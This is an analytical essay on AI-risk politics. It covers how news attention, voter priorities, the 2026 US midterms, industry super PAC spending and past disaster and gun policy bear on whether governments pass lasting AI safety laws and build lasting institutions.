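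These results favor the attention argument over the view that officials mainly lack knowledge. The ambassador who decides whether to declare a disaster usually lives in the country where it happened, and probably doesn't need American television to hear about it. Coverage seems to have changed how much the disaster mattered politically. Eisensee and Strömberg suggest several possible reasons, though they couldn't tell which applied. Viewers may lobby for aid, politicians may want good publicity, and officials may take coverage as a sign that the public cares.

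Decisions about disaster relief are much easier than decisions about AI, however. One official could release up to $25,000 at once, and hardly anyone would object. The closest equivalent in AI policy may be an agency's decision whether to investigate an incident. Crowded news could plausibly prevent an investigation that nobody opposed. A law requiring companies to delay new models would need many votes and face organised opposition, so one good week of coverage would make much less difference.

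The news also favoured sudden events. For every person killed by a volcano, almost 39,000 had to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage. An AI system breaking into a company's servers is a news event, like an eruption. If people gradually handed decisions to AI systems over ten years, the danger might be greater, but reporters would rarely have a particular event to report.

Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" and found the opposite. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the media had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Hilgartner and Bosk expected repetition to bore audiences, but over a few days a similar event seems to make a story more interesting. This is more encouraging for people who want steady coverage of AI incidents, though the finding doesn't show whether the effect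 would last through months of them.

Some people may deliberately time their actions for busy news days to avoid scrutiny. Ruben Durante and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in 2018 that Israeli attacks on Palestinians were more likely just before days when predictable events, such as elections or sports finals, would dominate American news. An AI company that discovers an incident itself could likewise wait for a busy news day to disclose it, but it would have less control over the timing if the victim went public first, as Hugging Face did.

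### What voters named in 2026

Each month, Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words, then sorts the answers into categories. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of adults named a problem in this category in August and September 2026, and fewer than 0.5% did in May, June and July. Economic problems of all kinds drew 38% in August and 31% in September. People can name several problems, so the September answers add up to 133%.

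The technology category is wider than AI risk because it could include complaints about smartphones or social media. It may also miss some worry about AI, since Gallup could count someone who mentions losing a job to AI under unemployment. The rise to 1% after the summer's disclosures may mean very little, because 1% of a typical Gallup sample of about 1,000 is only about ten people.

It is hard to blame the war for AI's low ranking, because almost no one named technology as the nation's top problem before the war began. Gallup (2026) had technology below 0.5% in November 2025 and at 1% in December, and Gallup's January and February polls again found it below 0.5%. The February poll, described in *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*, ended 12 days before the strikes on Iran. The war also didn't dominate people's answers once it had begun, since only 7% named war in the Middle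 East in September.

Living costs are a more plausible competitor, but they had been a priority long before the summer's AI incidents. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name the five most important problems for the government to work on in the coming year. Economic issues, immigration, personal finance and health care ranked highest. But worry about the economy doesn't seem to stop people from becoming concerned about something new. Throughout 2023, when concern about AI jumped, between 29% and 38% of Gallup's respondents named an economic problem, much as in 2026.

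Many more people pick AI as an important issue when pollsters list it than when respondents have to name an issue themselves. In an AP-NORC survey of 8 to 12 October 2026, 35% of adults called AI one of the most important issues for their vote, EconoTimes reported, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the Iran war. In the same week, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters to name the most important problem in their own words. Inflation was named by 22%. AI had no category of its own, and only 2% of answers fitted none of the categories.

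The table shows these polls beside an April survey of senior congressional staff by Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Each respondent picked the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in the midterms.

| Question | AI or technology | Iran, war or foreign policy | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this one of the most important issues for your vote? (adults, October) | 35% | 64% | 85% |
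| Which three issues will matter most to voters? (congressional staff, April) | 6% | 23% | 93% for inflation, 74% for the economy |
| What is the most important problem? (adults, September, several answers allowed) | 1% | 7% | 31% |
| What is the most important problem? (registered voters, October) | No category | 6% | 22% for inflation, 12% for the economy |

A person who picks AI from a list may care about it quite a lot but not think of it unprompted. The unprompted answers are probably a better guide for a politician deciding what to campaign on, but they are a poor guide to what governments work on. National security also drew only 1% in Gallup's September poll, yet the American government spends an enormous amount of money and time on it.

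Local effects of AI rank higher than these figures suggest. In a Gallup survey of registered voters from 1 to 19 October, 30% rated the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. A data centre proposed nearby can evidently compete with a war for some voters' attention, which technology in general can't.

### Limits on officials' time

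Voters' priorities may leave members of Congress less time for other issues, including AI. Sanders and Catalini (2026), in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, reported that about eight in ten registered voters, including large majorities of both parties, wanted lower living costs to be among the next Congress's highest priorities. About seven in ten wanted the same for ending the Iran war.

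In a Punchbowl News survey, only 6% of congressional staff put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues. But they answered before the summer's disclosures, and they were describing voters' priorities rather than their own work. An office could regard AI as a minor election issue and still have someone working on it full time.

None of these polls show that the war or living costs delayed any particular AI measure. Showing a delay would require finding a bill or rule that was moving forward before 28 February and then lost hearings, staff or floor time to the war. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would be a good case to study because it is cheap. If even this stalled when the war began and moved again when Congress was less busy, crowding out would be a convincing explanation. The number of AI bills introduced is weak evidence either way, because introducing a bill takes up almost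 none of Congress's shared time.

Organised interests and rivalry with China explain the most important American decisions against AI regulation better than a shortage of time does. A president too busy for AI would have left the existing rules alone, and acting against the states took some effort. The war can't explain these decisions, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and signed his own order against state regulation before it began.

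A lack of time is a more plausible explanation for what Congress hasn't done. Members can't easily postpone the briefings, funding requests and votes that a war brings, but they can nearly always postpone a bill about a future danger.

### Extinction and present harms

AI's harms may also compete with one another for attention. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023, as warnings of extinction spread, a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe. The article itself objects that people in rich countries may concentrate on possible future suffering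 and ignore people in poorer countries who are suffering now.

This distraction argument claims that one concern crowds out another, and whether that is true doesn't depend on how likely extinction is. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. The participants were from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

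Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its potential benefits. The researchers measured how concerned participants were about both catastrophic and present harms. If the distraction argument held for individuals, the catastrophic headlines should have lowered concern about present harms.

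The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. In every group, people remained much more worried about harms such as bias and job losses than about extinction. This fits the pandemic studies, in which people added a new worry without giving up an old one. We might also expect it when both dangers come from the same technology, since learning that AI could be dangerous in one way gives people little reason to think it safer in another.

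The experiment doesn't show whether the two kinds of harm compete for officials' time. A participant can express more concern about both, but a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on extinction can't also go to biased hiring software. The participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials hear from the same campaigners for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly treats the result as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

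Government action so far gives the distraction argument little support. Biden's 2023 order came at the height of the extinction warnings, yet it dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton researcher, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thought campaigners on present harms and campaigners on catastrophe had helped each other since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. One order and one researcher's change of mind are weak evidence, but they are not what critics of the extinction warnings would have predicted.

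Allaham and colleagues and the Swedish study of opinion pieces both found that other AI harms got much more attention in the news than extinction. Warnings of catastrophe may have helped make AI a bigger story overall, leaving more space for coverage of its other harms.

At the international summits, one part of AI policy did lose out to another, because a two-day meeting has time for only so many sessions. But catastrophic risk was the part that lost out, and governments' attention went mainly to how they might benefit from the technology.

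## Do elections discourage action on AI risk?

A politician who has time for AI risk may still expect to lose votes by acting on it. As soon as safety rules take effect, companies pay for tests, customers wait longer for new models, and the companies may campaign against whoever wrote the rules. The benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that may be years away. If the rules work, voters never see the disaster that was prevented, so they can't credit anyone for preventing it. Elections could therefore discourage prevention even if the public worried about AI all the time and no war ever competed for their attention.

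An example with invented numbers shows how weak the electoral incentive to prevent a disaster could be. Suppose a law would halve the yearly chance of a serious AI disaster, from 4% to 2%. Over a two-year term in the US House of Representatives, the chance would fall from about 8% to about 4%. In roughly 92 terms out of 100, no disaster would have happened even without the law. In another four, a disaster happens despite the law, and voters may well blame its sponsors. The law prevents a disaster in the remaining four, but voters can't tell these apart from the 92, and the sponsors lose some political support for backing the law in all 100.

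This reasoning assumes that voters judge politicians only by outcomes. Voters could also reward a politician for passing an AI safety law, and most Americans tell pollsters they want safety standards for AI. The best-known evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from natural disasters.

### What voters reward after a disaster

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined federal disaster spending and presidential votes in almost all of the 3,141 US counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so that a county that always votes Republican couldn't distort the result, and adjusted for national swings.

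Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but found no detectable reward for disaster preparedness spending. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them before. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, but they couldn't rule out that relief went to counties where the party was about to gain votes anyway.

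Voters were ignoring preparedness spending, even though it prevented more damage than it cost. A 1% rise in this spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single cycle.

Flood defences last longer than one cycle, but they wear out, and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. With 4% annual interest and 6% annual depreciation, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about 1.48 every four years. The total value of one dollar is therefore:

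7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about $3 to about $27, before counting uncertainty in the interest and depreciation rates. It is also an average over past projects, so the next dollar would prevent less damage if the government had already built the most useful defences. But even $3 would be a good return, and the government was spending very little on preparedness. For every dollar of relief, it spent 28 cents on preparedness before the 1988 election and 5 cents before the 2004 election.

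Relief spending rose in counties that suffered more damage, but preparedness spending didn't. Officials at the federal emergency agency told Healy and Malhotra that spending had shifted towards relief partly because critics had focused on failures to help victims after disasters such as Hurricane Andrew. An AI disaster could similarly lead to compensation and a faster emergency response, but no new limits on the systems that caused it.

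The reason for the voters' behaviour matters for AI. Part of it may be that voters reward payments to themselves and take public goods for granted, whether those goods come before or after a disaster. Short-sightedness may not be the cause, since voters gave no credit even for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when it was clear which president was responsible. They also gave no detectable credit for relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris, although the results were visible. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals.

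AI safety rules are public goods too. This evidence suggests that a government might win votes by compensating people who lose their jobs to AI, but not by preventing a catastrophe. However, a federal AI law could cause months of national debate, while a county flood project rarely makes national news. Voters may also have ignored preparedness because they knew little about it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes later research that attributed opposition to such spending to missing information and misconceptions about its advantages over relief.

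### When governments invest for the long term

Elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied how Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States made public pension policy. Canada, for instance, decided in 1997 to raise contributions to its national pension plan from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, and to invest the surplus for future pensioners. The increase reduced workers' take-home pay long before most of them would receive a pension.

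Jacobs argued that governments make such investments when three conditions are all met. Leaders must feel reasonably safe from losing the next election over the policy, they must believe it will deliver its long-term benefits, and political institutions must let them impose the costs on organised groups that would rather shift them to others.

Expected benefits are probably the hardest condition for AI regulation to meet. Officials can forecast the number of pensioners in 2045 fairly well because those people are already alive, but nobody can estimate with similar confidence how much a testing requirement would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Electoral safety should be easier, since most proposed AI rules would burden a few companies without reducing ordinary workers' pay. But those companies are well organised, so institutions would have to withstand their lobbying.

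If Jacobs is right, elections should discourage some politicians much more than others. Members of Congress who hold safe seats or are about to retire should be more willing to vote for costly AI rules than members in close races. Researchers could check this once Congress has held a few votes on such rules.

### What candidates said about AI in 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 provide some direct evidence on AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, gave them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few undecided.

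AI was a newly prominent issue in these elections. WilmerHale reported that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, on rising utility bills that people associated with data centres, and on the safety of children who use chatbots. It did not list catastrophe among these issues. Voters can already see the harms it did list, or expect them to reach their own families soon.

*The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, found ads mentioning AI or the accountability of technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor. It cites estimates that campaigns spent a combined $60 million on such ads. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads that mentioned Big Tech. This time, 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican campaigns used the theme.

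Most of these ads attached technology to complaints voters already had. Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, blamed data centres for higher bills. Other ads presented Republicans as corrupt for taking technology companies' money. As Leicht had predicted, many politicians used AI to make the arguments they were already making.

A few candidates did warn of AI's dangers, and Tech Oversight may have missed others. It searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", so it would have missed any ad about losing control of AI that didn't use one of its search terms. The group also published its count just before the election, partly to persuade Democrats to keep attacking the industry. But it rightly notes that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them, so candidates evidently thought that ads about electricity bills would win more votes than ads about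 human extinction.

Data centres were also prominent in races for governor. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that their platforms included hard-line positions on data centres.

### What the campaign groups spent

Most outside spending on AI in these elections went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put the spending of AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. That is far less than the $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center found AI companies and investors had put into political groups, partly because the groups didn't spend everything they had. Leading the Future, the largest industry network,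 still had more than $20 million.

Groups that favour tighter rules spent $44.4 million, while the industry's side spent $27.9 million. But much of the money for tighter rules also came from the industry, since Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the Public First network. The table summarises the results Gage lists for four of the groups.

| Group | Main backers | Results in the general election |
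|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against strict regulation | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Lost three competitive races; won safe seats and one other House race, in Florida |
| Public First, for binding safety rules | Anthropic and some of its staff | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Tomorrow Together, against the industry's allies | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | All six candidates it opposed lost |
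| Guardrails Alliance, against the industry's allies | AI-industry employees and two educators' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's most expensive loss was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent at least $3.2 million supporting Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts this as the group's only competitive race, while Gage also counts House races in Montana and North Carolina. Both say the group lost every race they consider competitive.

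Overall win rates are a poor guide to a group's influence, because groups can raise them by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to losing candidates, yet it could advertise a success rate of 92%.

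The perfect records of the two groups that attacked the industry's allies are also less impressive than they look. Their 11 victories came against ten candidates, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage herself warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the national swing to Democrats.

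Public First's results are more informative, because it supported candidates in both parties. The Democrats it supported won and nearly all the Republicans lost, which is what we would expect if party mattered much more than AI. If its money or its candidates' positions on AI had decided these races, its Republicans should have done well too. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The results also set back its attempt to build support among Republicans.

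One of its winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. His victory shows that a politician can work on catastrophic risk and still win higher office. But he ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win, so he had something like the electoral safety that Jacobs describes.

The results could still weaken the industry in Congress. Much of a super PAC's influence comes from politicians' fear that it will spend against them, as White observes of the cryptocurrency groups. A legislator who saw Leading the Future lose in South Carolina may fear it less, even if AI had nothing to do with the result.

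### Whether AI decided votes

Polls differed widely on how much AI influenced voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage reports, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) drew a similar conclusion from exit polls. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

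The difference probably comes mostly from how the questions were asked. The 1% seems to be the share of voters who gave AI as their main reason, and AI rarely comes first. In polls before the election, too, more people picked AI from a list than named it unprompted. The economy ranks high on both kinds of question. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters considered the economy very important to their vote.

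Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Both accounts could be right if AI mainly strengthened other complaints. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a *Newsweek* panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

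Local votes on data centres are the clearest exception. Developers lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures to what Gage describes as an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre built in their community. Voters do act against a downside of AI when it is visible, local and on the ballot by itself.

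The midterms suggest that catastrophic risk wins few votes, but none of this evidence shows that voters would punish a politician for trying to prevent a catastrophe. Few candidates campaigned on the issue, so voters had little chance to respond. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. Winning few votes is a weaker obstacle than losing them, so a politician who cares about catastrophic risk for reasons other than votes could probably act without much fear of the electorate.

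### What the new Congress could do

Elections can also make action easier by replacing the people who were blocking it. They supply the favourable politics that a policy window needs. The new Congress sits from January 2027, and a proposal is ready: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters endorsed guardrails for AI and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

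Hashim expects Congress to pass something stronger than that bill within a few months. He thinks it would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and leave states more freedom to make their own rules. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 55 seats the Democrats would have to win over five Republicans. He thinks the defeat will make Republicans more willing to oppose President Trump and AI companies more willing to compromise.

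Trump could still veto the bill. To override him, Democrats would need two-thirds of both houses, which by WilmerHale's count means winning over about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Hashim thinks the president might sign, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers whose advice put him in this position. But Trump can't run for a third term, so he has less to fear from voters than almost anyone in Congress. He could equally decide that the danger of losing to China matters more than the midterms.

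Congress can investigate AI without the president's signature. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda in January. It predicts hearings, document requests and subpoenas about how federal agencies are handling AI, and closer scrutiny of how companies test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. WilmerHale advises companies on investigations, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger. Still, committee chairs can start an inquiry without any Republican votes, and it would give them publicity as well as information.

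The next election is already limiting what Democrats may want to pass. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that voters will judge the party in 2028 by whether its AI policies have changed their daily lives. They also expect this pressure to divide Democrats, who won with many different kinds of candidate and little agreement about AI. A law that lowers electricity bills near data centres could change voters' daily lives within two years, but one that slightly lowers the chance of a catastrophe couldn't, even if it were far more valuable.

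The order in which Congress acts will be evidence of whether elections discourage prevention. If they do, we would expect laws on data centres, children's chatbots and jobs to pass first, and rules on catastrophic risk to stall or pass only as parts of those laws. If Hashim's forecast of mandatory testing and approval comes true in early 2027, the electoral obstacle is weaker than the theory suggests, at least just after an election, when the next one is furthest away.

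### A comparison with China

If elections were the main obstacle to early action on AI risk, China's leaders should find it easier to act, because they face no competitive elections. On 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterms, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet ifeng.

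This is an announcement, and earlier plans have produced little. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but did not produce one. China also differs from the United States in too many other ways for one comparison to isolate the effect of elections. The Communist Party has its own reasons to control the information people get from AI systems, and it can give companies orders that American companies would fight by suing or lobbying. The absence of elections also does not guarantee patience, because Chinese officials compete for promotion partly on the economic growth they deliver within a few years.

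Elected governments also differ a great deal from one another. The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024, less than three months before its members faced voters. The Act set binding rules for the most powerful models, while the US Congress, whose members also face elections, passed none.

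## Does attention produce lasting law and institutions?

Attention to AI risk doesn't have to last if a government uses it to pass a law or found an agency that keeps working afterwards. Downs expected such institutions to persist, but he left unclear whether governments act before the public loses interest. Researchers have since studied what bursts of attention left behind in other fields, mostly in the United States. The record for AI is still short, but governments adopted several measures after the alarm of 2023 and have begun to respond to the incidents of 2026.

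### American agencies from 1933 to 1982

Peters and Hogwood looked for the issue-attention cycle in the structure of the US federal government. They used its official manual to record each time it created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted the 2,071 changes by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak. The environment was the most extreme case, with 67% of its changes coming after 1969.

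The comparison between government activity and public interest uses 79 Gallup polls that asked people to name the country's most important problem. Their answers covered twelve of the policy areas. In seven, government activity peaked in the same decade as public interest, and in four it peaked a decade later. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked first.

So governments did usually respond, but grouping events by decade is too coarse to show whether they responded before interest faded. If the public had lost interest in a problem in 1961 and Congress had founded an agency for it in 1969, both events would have been counted in the same decade. AI's history as a public issue since ChatGPT covers less than half a decade.

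Peters and Hogwood also found that activity falls after a peak, but not all the way back to its earlier level. They could check this only in the five areas where the data covered enough time on both sides of the peak. On average, these areas were 66% more active after the peak decade than before it. The table gives the number of changes per year in each area, calculated from their counts.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Before | During | After |
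|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Education | 1960s | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Welfare is close to the pattern Downs described. Activity more than tripled in the decade of the War on Poverty, then fell, but only to about twice its earlier rate. The other areas fit less well. Defence stayed active partly because the Cold War followed the Second World War, so the problem had not gone away. In education, the creation of new organisations peaked in the 1960s, but overall activity kept rising afterwards. Peters and Hogwood count transportation among the areas that became more active, but it had fewer changes per year after its peak than before it.

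Once an agency exists, its staff want to keep their jobs, the people it serves have benefits to lose, and nobody has to argue that the problem is the government's business. Governments that want something different therefore tend to replace the agency with a new one that has a similar purpose, which Peters and Hogwood call succession. In commerce, successions made up 38% of organizational changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s.

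However, counting organisations doesn't measure whether they do any good. Replacing a small office counts as much as founding a cabinet department. Abolishing an agency also counts as activity, so a government that dismantled its environmental agencies would be recorded as highly active on the environment. Policy can also change without any reorganisation, as it did when the Army Corps of Engineers began to take the environment more seriously. The asymmetry is decent evidence that governments stay involved with a problem, but much weaker evidence that they keep protecting people from it.

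### Why some disasters change policy

Birkland, who defined focusing events, found that similar amounts of destruction can have very different effects on policy. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he credits earthquakes such as the 1994 one at Northridge, California, with triggering policy changes. He could think of only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state policy as much. In *After Disaster*, he pointed to organisation as one reason. A long-standing community of seismologists and engineers presses for better building codes and more research after every large earthquake, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes.

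A proposal also has a better chance if it addresses the harm that people have just seen. The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled oil along the coast. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for about 14 years, largely because members disagreed over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place and phased out single-hull tankers. The Act is still in force. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon spill did not help a climate bill that was only loosely about oil spills.

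A disaster can also produce a large and lasting change that has little to do with what went wrong. After the attacks of September 11, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security and moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into it. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that the attacks gave little reason for this reorganization. Emergency workers in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well. The failures had been in intelligence, military planning and immigration controls, yet the FBI and the CIA stayed outside the new department. FEMA was politically weaker than they were and could not resist the move.

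The reorganisation moved money and attention from natural disasters to terrorism. FEMA also lost its responsibility for preparedness, and Congress gave it back only in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina. Birkland concedes that Katrina might have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s, and that the agency's decline had begun before the attacks. Still, in a count like Peters and Hogwood's, these years would look like a vigorous response to a problem.

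Birkland's 2006 book on the subject distinguishes policy change from policy learning, according to a 2007 review, *Lessons of Disaster*. For AI, the distinction matters most if the first serious disaster is a poor guide to later ones. A government that reacts to a cyberattack by reorganising its cybersecurity agencies may be no better prepared for an AI system that deceives its testers.

### Mass shootings and the party in power

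Attention can even strengthen the side that wants weaker rules. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 gun bills from 1990 to 2014 across all 50 American states, of which 3,199 became law. They compared each state's bills before and after a mass shooting with those in other states. Mass shootings cause only about 0.13% of American gun deaths, and their timing is close to random, so a jump in legislation after one is probably a reaction to the shooting itself.

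State legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. One death in a mass shooting had roughly as much effect as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, though this estimate is imprecise. An hour of gun-related coverage on the national evening news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills.

Luca and colleagues found that in states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions more than doubled after a mass shooting. Florida's legislature, for example, responded to the killings at a high school in Parkland by letting teachers carry guns in school. The study found no significant effect on laws passed by Democratic legislatures, or on laws that tightened restrictions.

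The study could easily have missed a modest increase in tighter laws. Two people classified each law from only a summary, and they disagreed about 48% of the laws. After shootings that killed at least ten people, tighter laws did increase under both parties, but this result depends on only 11 cases. The method also can't detect a reaction that spreads across the whole country.

Organisation may again be part of the explanation, since gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects this to matter less in future, because the gun-control movement now has well-informed advocates ready to promote specific policies whenever the issue makes news.

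American parties have held their positions on guns for decades, while their positions on AI are still forming. But a government that fears losing to China could react to an AI disaster by spending more on its own AI systems, just as Florida reacted to a shooting with more guns. Who holds power when the disaster happens would then matter as much as the amount of attention it gets.

### What followed the alarm of 2023

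President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the US government and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than 15 months.

Between Biden's executive order on AI and its repeal, the party in the White House changed but concern in Pew's surveys hardly did, so fading alarm doesn't explain the repeal well. The Republican platform of 2024 had promised to repeal the order, and Trump could do so without a vote in Congress because it was only an executive order.

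Britain and the United States both launched AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test the most powerful models. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the British one grew out of a taskforce to which the government had given £100 million earlier that year. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute survived the revocation of Biden's order, but in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

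These are successions in Peters and Hogwood's sense, and they show why what institutions do matters more than how many there are. The British institute kept its work on severe risks and dropped some other subjects. The American one took on a duty that could put it in conflict with other countries' safety rules. Both governments still kept staff who know how to test models, and a later government can build on their expertise much faster than it could start again.

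The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. When attention to AI rose in 2023, the bill was already in progress, and the main question was whether to extend it to general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Kraus points out that France had proposed covering these models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them in late 2023, when alarm about AI was at its height. By then France had its own AI company, Mistral, to protect.

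The rules survived in reduced form, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, companies that release general-purpose models have had to document them, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks, including loss of control. The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to as late as August 2028. The Commission also withdrew a separate directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The proposed delays did not apply to the duties of companies that make the most powerful models, so Europe has been more willing to relax its rules on everyday uses than its rules aimed at preventing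 catastrophe.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down, to hire outside auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

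This law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require a shutdown mechanism or outside audits. Perry and Uuk warned that policy windows close easily, but here the advocates got a second one within a year, although they had to accept a weaker law.

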